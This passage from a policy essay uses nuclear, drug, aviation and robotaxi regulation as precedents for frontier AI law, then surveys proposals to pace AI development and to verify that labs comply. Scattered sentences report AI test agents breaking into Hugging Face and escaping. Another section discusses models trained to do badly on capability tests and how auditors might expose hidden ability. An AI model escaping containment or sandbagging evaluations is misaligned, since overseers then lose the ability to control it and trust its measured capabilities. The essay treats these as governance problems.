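But the industry was in trouble for other reasons too. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered from 1975 to 1978, the years before the Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules. Cheap natural gas later made new reactors even less attractive.

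In a 2020 *Joule* paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied five decades of American nuclear plant construction. Indirect expenses such as engineering and labor supervision accounted for more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. On recent projects, workers' productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

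These causes are hard to separate because they make each other worse. Suppose a builder borrows $1 billion at 10% interest and spends it evenly during construction. The debt reaches about $1.35 billion if the work takes six years and $1.87 billion if it takes twelve. At 5%, the totals are $1.16 billion and $1.36 billion. The six-year delay therefore costs about $520 million at the higher rate and $200 million at the lower one. A critic would be partly right to blame either the regulator for the delay or the central bank for the interest.

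Regulation, especially changing regulation, probably contributed substantially to the rise in costs but didn't cause all of it. Georgia's two Vogtle reactors were finished about seven years late, at a total cost of around $35 billion, even though they had a combined license before full construction began. The delays and overruns came after an incomplete design, construction problems and the bankruptcy of their main contractor.

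Both parties have since tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, reduced fees for some applicants and required the NRC to regulate more efficiently. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to overhaul its rules. Reactors take so long to build that it is too early to tell from either reform how much licensing was holding the industry back.

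This history is a stronger argument against strict AI licensing with requirements that keep changing than against audits or incident reports. Even under licensing, an AI developer is less likely than a reactor builder to face new rules halfway through, because a training run takes months rather than a decade.

### Insuring against a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and companies wouldn't build reactors without coverage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required owners of large plants to buy $60 million of private insurance. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. The arrangement was meant to last ten years, until private insurers had enough experience to take over.

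Congress has extended the law repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065, 108 years after it was passed as a ten-year measure. As with the PATRIOT Act, expiry dates gave Congress occasions to improve the law while keeping it. In the 1960s, Congress made it easier for victims of a serious accident to claim without proving negligence. In 1975 it began replacing the government's money with a pool of industry money, and later renewals made the pool larger.

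Each large reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage above this cap. Compensation and cleanup after Fukushima have cost several times $16 billion, so the cap could leave victims or taxpayers with most of the bill. The cap also gives owners less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

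An AI pool would have far fewer members. If only five developers contributed, each would owe about $3 billion to match the $16 billion. The largest companies could afford that, but the total would cover only a small part of the damage from a pandemic that killed a million people. Investigators would also have more trouble deciding who was responsible. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator liable, and the operator is easy to identify, while an AI disaster might involve a developer, a company that fine-tuned the model and a criminal who used it.

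Still, the basic exchange is worth copying. The nuclear industry got a limit on liability, and the public got money set aside in advance and an easier way to claim it. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs near-total immunity without any such fund, so victims would get much less in return.

### Narrow rules, but rarely temporary ones

Nuclear law mostly supports targeted oversight. The NRC regulates those who build reactors or handle nuclear material, not everyone who uses electricity, and the IAEA concentrates on materials that could go into a bomb. A frontier AI law that covered only a few developers would follow the same pattern.

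The nuclear analogy offers weaker support for expiry dates. The NPT began with a 25-year term, but its members made it permanent in 1995. The Price-Anderson Act has never lapsed permanently. Reactor licenses do expire, usually after 40 years, but the NRC can renew them for 20 years at a time and has done so for most plants. An April 2025 executive order told the NRC and other energy agencies to add expiry dates to many regulations, though it exempted permitting systems that Congress had authorized. The order came almost seven decades after the first commercial plant opened, and it was meant to remove old rules rather than test new ones.

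Permanent rules make sense for nuclear material because it stays dangerous for so long. Plutonium-239, the main plutonium isotope used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The security case for restricting a particular AI model often lasts only months, but developers keep releasing new models. The nuclear precedent is therefore compatible with short restrictions on individual models under a lasting regulator, and it gives little reason to let the regulator's powers expire after three years.

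## Medicines, aviation and driverless cars as precedents

Drug companies, aircraft makers and robotaxi operators, like AI developers, keep releasing new products, and their regulators have to decide whether each one is safe enough.

| | Medicines | Aviation | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies that want to sell a drug | Aircraft makers, airlines, pilots and mechanics | Companies that test or run driverless vehicles |
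| Result it demands | Proof that the drug is safe and works for a stated use | Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" | No "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury |
| When review happens | Approval has no end date, but the user-fee law expires every five years | Certificates have no end date, but regulators order fixes when faults appear | At each major change, or whenever the regulator sees a danger |
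| What it costs | About $1 billion to $2.6 billion per successful drug, only partly because of regulation | Usually five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft | At least 100,000 test miles and a written safety case |

### Medicines and the two errors

Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it sent safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. Congress responded with a law that made companies wait for approval and prove that their drugs worked. The law only loosely fit the disaster, because thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had stopped it with the powers the FDA already had.

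A drug regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after five years on the market, and the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Delay can also do harm. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew the tablets within a few years, so the American delay may have prevented such injuries.

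Victims of a bad drug can sue and testify before Congress, while the families of people who die waiting for a good drug may never know it existed. This gives drug regulators a reason to be too cautious, as it would an AI regulator. But the person who takes a risky drug is usually the one who hopes to benefit from it, so a regulator can sometimes let patients choose, whereas people harmed by an escaped AI agent have not chosen the risk.

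In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of delay. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using a model based on the earlier period, Peltzman attributed essentially the whole drop to the 1962 law. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

Critics pointed out that the decline had begun before the law and also happened abroad. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen only as much as Britain's without the law, the law roughly halved it. That is still a large reduction, and the estimate may be too low, since Britain tightened its own rules after thalidomide.

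Some of the missing drugs also would not have worked. The FDA had experts check products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and it eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, or about 31%. Peltzman thought that doctors soon learned to avoid useless drugs. If he was right, the law saved patients less than one would expect from that figure.

### Early access in exchange for later proof

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS who couldn't wait for long trials. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumor, but the company must later prove that patients live longer or feel better.

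That proof often doesn't arrive. A 2024 *JAMA* study by Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, further trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of them. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, got accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

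Makena stayed on the market so long because its approval continued until the agency successfully made the case for ending it. An AI law could reverse that default by giving developers provisional permission to release a model. The permission would lapse on a set date unless the developer supplied the missing evidence. The expiry date would then apply to the product instead of the rule. This would work for a model on the developer's own servers but not for published weights.

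Congress put a different time limit on the FDA's funding by having the industry fees come up for renewal every five years. A company now pays more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, and in return the agency aims to finish most standard reviews in ten months and urgent ones in six. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

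The present fee law runs until September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the fees would end but companies would still need approval to sell a drug. Frontier AI laws could likewise make the duty to undergo audits permanent and set a fixed term for the fees, deadlines and thresholds. Lawmakers would then have to revisit those details, but without putting the whole regime at risk.

### Why a drug trial suits a general-purpose model badly

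A drug trial can be decisive because it tests a narrow question. Suppose a disease kills 20% of patients within a year and a new drug would cut that to 10%. A trial with about 200 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Before the trial starts, the researchers decide who counts as a patient, what counts as success and when to stop.

Drugs are tested for specific conditions, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Wang and colleagues argue that such models lack three properties that make task-specific AI easier to evaluate: an obvious target, a limited scope, and results that other evaluators can reproduce. A trial could show that a model drafts good contracts without testing its chemistry advice. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a condition that the FDA never assessed, and almost every use of a general-purpose model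 would be off-label in the same sense.

The worst harms would also fall on people outside the trial. Researchers could give a model to half the volunteers and compare the two groups, but they would learn nothing about a cyberattack on somebody else. The Swedish mammography trial avoided most of these problems because the software did one task and the researchers could count cancers. Drug approval is therefore a good precedent for regulating some uses of AI, but a poor one for deciding whether a frontier model is safe in general.

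### Aviation: learning from failures

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which engineers interpret as about one per billion flight hours for each kind of fault. If 5,000 planes of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 450 million hours. A fault at that limit would be expected to cause 0.45 catastrophes, so it would probably never bring down any of the planes.

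Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, so the figure, like its nuclear counterpart, depends on calculations and on what investigators learn from accidents. AI developers could adopt the practice of learning from failures more easily than they could adopt the figure itself.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system so that such warnings would reach other airlines. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for someone who promptly reports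 an unintentional violation. The system has received more than two million reports.

AI engineers could report near misses in the same way, including those their employers would rather not publicize. A confidential channel is suited to analyzing causes, but it couldn't replace a duty to notify victims such as the Australian agency.

Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes there in just over three years. Even so, aviation's overall safety record is excellent. In the almost 16 years before that collision, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person.

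A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can't write rules or impose fines, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages. These limits make it easier for companies to cooperate, and the board's independence lets it criticize the FAA. No American agency has an equivalent role for AI, and OpenAI investigated its own models' break-in at Hugging Face. An independent investigator would need developers to preserve their logs, just as airlines must carry flight recorders.

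### The 737 MAX and private audits

One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The software acted on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing changed the software so it could move the tail about four times as far, and key FAA officials didn't know. The MAX was also exempt from some newer requirements because it was legally a modification of a plane the FAA had certified in 1967. The EU code of practice's exemption for models similar to safe ones carries the same risk, because a small change can make a familiar product dangerous.

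After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came just over four months after the first, and the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

An IVO would be more independent of its client than Boeing's employees were of Boeing. But it would still depend on the client for its income and much of its information, and missing information mattered at least as much as financial dependence in the MAX case. The remedy is to require developers to list every significant change since the last assessment, and to keep enough government experts to repeat some of the auditors' work. Congress went part of the way in 2020, when it gave the FAA power to approve the Boeing employees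 who act on the agency's behalf and set penalties for managers who pressure them. Congress kept delegation because the FAA couldn't do all the work alone, and an AI regulator probably couldn't either.

### Waymo and the California freeway ban

California lets driverless cars onto its roads in stages. Under Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules from April 2026, a company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to carry paying passengers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 miles at each test phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, as well as a safety case. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, its vehicles' speed, and where and in what weather they operate.

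The required mileage is enough to identify an obviously bad driving system, but little more. Driving 50,000 miles without a serious crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that such crashes happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so it would take about 240 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that a driverless car was at least as safe.

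Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has now driven further than that. According to company figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, and 95% fewer causing serious injuries or worse. The record on deaths is less conclusive. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. If even one death is counted, the mileage alone would show only that deaths happen less than once every 57 million miles.

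An insurer-funded study supports the main finding but gives a smaller figure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read crash accounts to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless operators must report even trivial bumps, so counting every reported crash would have been unfair to Waymo. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

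A good average safety record can hide a specific weakness. On May 18, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The company paused its freeway service, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three more cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic.

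On November 11 the DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them, although the company says there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), it also announced two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One of the recalls still had no fix at the end of the month.

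The ban was narrow, because Waymo could keep providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It responded to results, since the DMV left the design of the solution to the company. It is also reversible. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that it will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Because the ban has no expiry date, a slow regulator could prolong it by withholding its judgment. Still, Waymo knows what it has to fix, whereas Anthropic did not when the government restricted Fable in June.

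Waymo's strong overall record doesn't show that the ban was a mistake. The company began offering freeway rides to California passengers only in November 2025, so most of its miles were probably on other roads. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the cars and software also make the older figures harder to interpret. But if Waymo drives more safely on freeways than the people who replace it, the ban leads to more deaths, as the second drug-approval error does.

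The rules also burden companies. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that any of seven kinds of change, including a change in the days of operation, requires a modified permit and can mean more test miles and paperwork. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk," so a company can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the DMV.

A reversible restriction can also end a business. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the agency accused the company of withholding video. Cruise never resumed driverless service in the state, and General Motors stopped funding it 14 months after the suspension.

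The most useful lesson for AI from this precedent is that a modest danger justified a modest restriction. The DMV could act on near misses because it was only closing some roads to one company, not shutting the company down. The FRONTIER Act sets a far higher threshold for emergency orders. A regulator with more limited powers could have cut off OpenAI's test agents from the internet after their first escape, then restored access once the company showed that its controls worked. However, construction zones are visible and cars stay on the road, whereas an AI regulator would usually have to learn of an escape from the developer.

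### Choosing convenient precedents

Governor Newsom's expert group used history more systematically than most participants in the debate. In their 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on moments when a different policy could plausibly have changed the outcome. They drew their main lessons from three cases:

- *Internet security.* The first designers built networks for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines in a day. By the time the internet was commercial, its weaknesses were very hard to remove.
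- *Tobacco.* Companies funded campaigns to cast doubt on evidence that their own research had confirmed. Weak federal rules also displaced stronger state efforts, a precedent that opponents of preemption could use.
- *Fossil fuels.* Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty.

Bommasani and colleagues use these cases to argue for early action, disclosure and outside checks. They also cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt requirements as examples of regulation that protected people without ruining an industry. They acknowledge that AI companies may not share the tobacco industry's motives, and that countries can contain pesticides more easily than software.

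In all six cases, however, either regulation worked or its absence did harm. None is an example of regulation doing more harm than good, although Peltzman's account of the 1962 drug law would have been an obvious candidate. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year, but Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers canceled out the benefits of safety rules by driving less carefully. Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect or none.

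Opponents of regulation also choose cases that support their view. Thierer cites the internet as proof that light regulation lets an industry flourish, while Bommasani and colleagues use it to show the harm caused by neglecting security. Both are right about the part they describe. If rules had helped ten of twenty industries and harmed the other ten, either side could write a persuasive report about three of them using only true statements.

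A fairer comparison would start with the features that matter for frontier AI, such as a few large producers, danger to bystanders and rapid change, and then examine every technology that shares them. The list would be short and the results might well be mixed, but neither side could choose examples based on how they turned out.

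## Pauses and pacing: the case that temporary oversight is too little

Unlike a new aircraft, a new AI model helps to design the next one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on June 4, 2026, that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. The company also warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. If that happens, audits may come too late. The FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers would report on the largest developers every six months, and a company that finished a new generation of models every six weeks would complete four between reports.

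The lead sponsors of the three strongest state AI laws share this worry. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), they say coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without stopping it. People often confuse it with pauses and bans, which work differently:

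| Measure | What it does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | Stops an activity for a set time | The date |
| Indefinite prohibition | Stops an activity with no end date | A new decision |
| Conditional trigger | Stops or restricts an activity only if a test or event reveals a danger | Proof that the danger is under control |
| Pacing | Lets development continue at a limited speed | Whatever the rule specifies, or nothing |

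### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organized an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Elon Musk signed it, but no major developer paused. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't commit them to any policy.

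*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead made pauses conditional on test results. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop some of its work and notify other developers, who would stop related work until adequate safeguards were in place. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

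In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than its earlier demand and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The organizers' polling found 64% support for this, against 5% for the status quo. The prohibition looks temporary but would in practice be indefinite, because the organizers named nobody to judge whether the two conditions had been met.

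Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asks how researchers would have used the time, since the models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to slow down later rather than earlier, but waiting works only if people recognize the right moment before it passes.

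### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Their only request was that the US government support international work on tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that automated research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country would slow down alone.

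The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. By August 4 it had more than 1,300, as Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey noted in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In an early count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Most employees hadn't signed, but the list included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but xAI was absent.

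The modest request attracted people who would not have signed a call for a pause. Dean Ball co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating developers by their spending and now works at OpenAI. He said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, called the letter progress but said it was still "softpedaling." He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. thezvi prefers Soares's wording on the merits but thinks many signatories would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop."

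The letter also gave little evidence. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the letter's claims one by one in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found reasonable support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating their research. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled roughly every seven months. It was less clear whether this speeds up progress overall. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. Amodei wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer.

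### Limiting compute or the age of models

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared a week after the letter. The project's researchers, who forecast AI development, call their ideas tentative. They propose four options for American companies:

1. *A stopgap.* Companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so nobody could train a better model.
2. *Minimum shares of compute.* At least 70% would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for improving models.
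3. *An age limit.* Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. *A risk limit.* Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

The government would start with the first option if danger were close, move on to the second or third but not both, and adopt the fourth once competent assessors existed.

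The publication requirement gives companies little reason to disguise capability research as safety work. Most research improves both, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two. But a company that has to publish its code and results would pay for all the computation while its competitors also benefited. The drawback is that companies won't test safety methods on their secret production systems if they then have to publish the details. AI Futures would therefore begin with a share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share only when the arrangement was producing more safety than capability.

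A developer could also get around the rule through its customers, for example by having an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buying the data. AI Futures proposes banning such purchases, as well as training on customers' data, and placing auditors inside the companies to check compliance.

For a company that had been spending 60% of its compute on improving its models, the effective share would fall to 10%. This includes the published safety research, which AI Futures assumes would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would. Experiments that had taken one month would take six. But if the company doubled its total compute every year, it would return to its old absolute level of research in a little over two and a half years.

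The shares therefore can't stay fixed. Officials would track the capabilities of all models, including internal ones, on a combined index that includes some secret tests. If progress was still too fast, they would tighten the shares. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, so auditors could give a model extra training on the tested tasks and see whether hidden ability emerged.

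The age limit automatically adjusts to the pace of progress. A company that finishes a new model every 90 days would have to do its research with a model three generations old. If automation cut that interval to 30 days, the research model would be nine generations old. Companies would also have a reason to release a model to the public long before using it to build the next one. AI Futures expects that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept this rule, since it would be a small burden if they are right.

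Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and said the delay could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). If Anthropic produced a new model every 90 days, it could still use the newest one for this work on 76 of those days. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. For a law covering everyone, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

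The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopeless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that humanity is six generations of models away from losing control, so six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic stopped alone, the direct delay would last only until OpenAI or Google caught up, so Häggström's case depends heavily on the example persuading others. But he is right that a 14-day wait works more as a demonstration than as a safeguard.

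### Waiting for a threshold

Fist and colleagues would slow things down only once automated research crossed a specified danger threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move computing power and staff away from the risky research. Companies would use some of these resources to spread existing AI more widely, by building new applications and adding capacity for customers. They would use the rest to make further automation safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defenses.

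Under this plan, AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Fist and colleagues don't want to delay cures and economic growth because of a danger that may never appear. They also fear that without a plan, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers.

Choosing the threshold is the difficult part. One example from Fist and colleagues is an AI system that develops an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms in which they found weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell whether those discoveries would have met that threshold. Officials would need access to secret results and prior agreement on what counts as "efficient" and "widely used." Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI work out voluntary guidelines with the companies now.

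These plans fit the first thesis to different degrees. All of them are targeted, but minimum shares of compute are prescriptive because they restrict how companies use their own machines. AI Futures' risk limit is the outcome-focused option and the hardest to measure.

### A compute treaty and the Manchester Compact

A draft treaty from November 2025 would go much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold for a frontier model. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using existing AI, but frontier development would stop until it could proceed safely.

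A cap on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, developers could match today's 10^26-operation models under the cap in almost nine years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brought superintelligence closer. That ban would be far harder to enforce than a limit on data centers, since researchers can improve algorithms without one. The drafters concede that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, and might create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they consider the danger of a race greater.

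Britain's government has chosen an easier goal. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
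- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits speed or compute. Burnham's central principle, that humans must always retain control, could justify a ban on AI that builds its successors without human help, but the announcement includes no such proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish suggested standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. For now the compact is closer to international transparency and audits than to pacing. That should make it easier to sign, though Häggström should find it less satisfying.

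### Who could order a slowdown

AI Futures believes the US government could already make companies pace their work, with little preparation, though some versions might need approval from Congress. That seems optimistic, because the June restrictions on Anthropic's models relied on an untested reading of export law, and the FRONTIER Act's 90-day emergency orders would suit a temporary halt much better than a lasting rule about shares of compute. AI Futures also thinks an agency with the power to compel audits might need a new statute.

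Rival companies could try to agree among themselves to hold back better products, but competition law is an obstacle because such an agreement resembles a cartel. Amodei accepts that, for this reason, some forms of coordination will need government support.

That support is missing in Washington. President Trump sees AI as a contest with China and has rejected calls to slow down (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices on September 29, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

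### Checking on a rival

Within one country, auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties may be enough to enforce a slowdown. Anthropic has already begun giving outside evaluators employee-like access. The United States and China would not trust each other's auditors so easily, and each would gain by cheating while the other complied. Fist and colleagues describe several ways to check without exposing trade secrets:

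- *Power meters.* Training tends to use more electricity than serving customers, with large synchronized peaks.
- *Secure chips.* The hardware itself could report what kind of work it had done.
- *Spot checks.* Inspectors could have an automated system re-run a small sample of a data center's jobs and compare the results.
- *AI inspectors.* A trusted model could examine secret records, answer only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

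Spot checks could catch forbidden training that is spread over many jobs. If inspectors re-ran a random 1% of jobs, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching someone who had spread the training over 300 jobs, but only about a 10% chance if it took ten. The method works only on data centers that the inspectors know about, and an operator could make the power draw of training look like that of ordinary use.

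None of these verification technologies is ready, and by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Until they mature, a reliable agreement would depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centers. Fist and colleagues warn that pacing could then become "a euphemism for pausing." This is the best argument for the letter's modest request, because a government that waits for an emergency before funding verification will have only inspections and shutdowns to choose from.

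### What builds up during a pause

A pause on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips. If computing power doubled every year, developers would come out of a three-year pause with eight times as much. If they also kept improving their algorithms, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, the same chips would accomplish about 4.8 times as much. Together, these gains would allow a sudden jump of about 38-fold in effective computing power. Without the pause, society would have had three years to watch that increase happen.

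AI Futures takes this danger seriously for international agreements and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction," which would put both sides' chips at risk if the deal collapsed. A less alarming answer is to lift the limits in stages, so that the first models after a pause are only slightly larger than the last ones before it. Rules that slow progress without stopping it also leave a smaller gap to make up.

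An expiry date can make the problem worse. If companies know when a restriction will end, they can stockpile chips, data and ideas to use afterwards. A sunset clause that works well for audits is therefore riskier for a pause, unless the law replaces the pause with limits on the pace of development.

### Deciding when to start and stop

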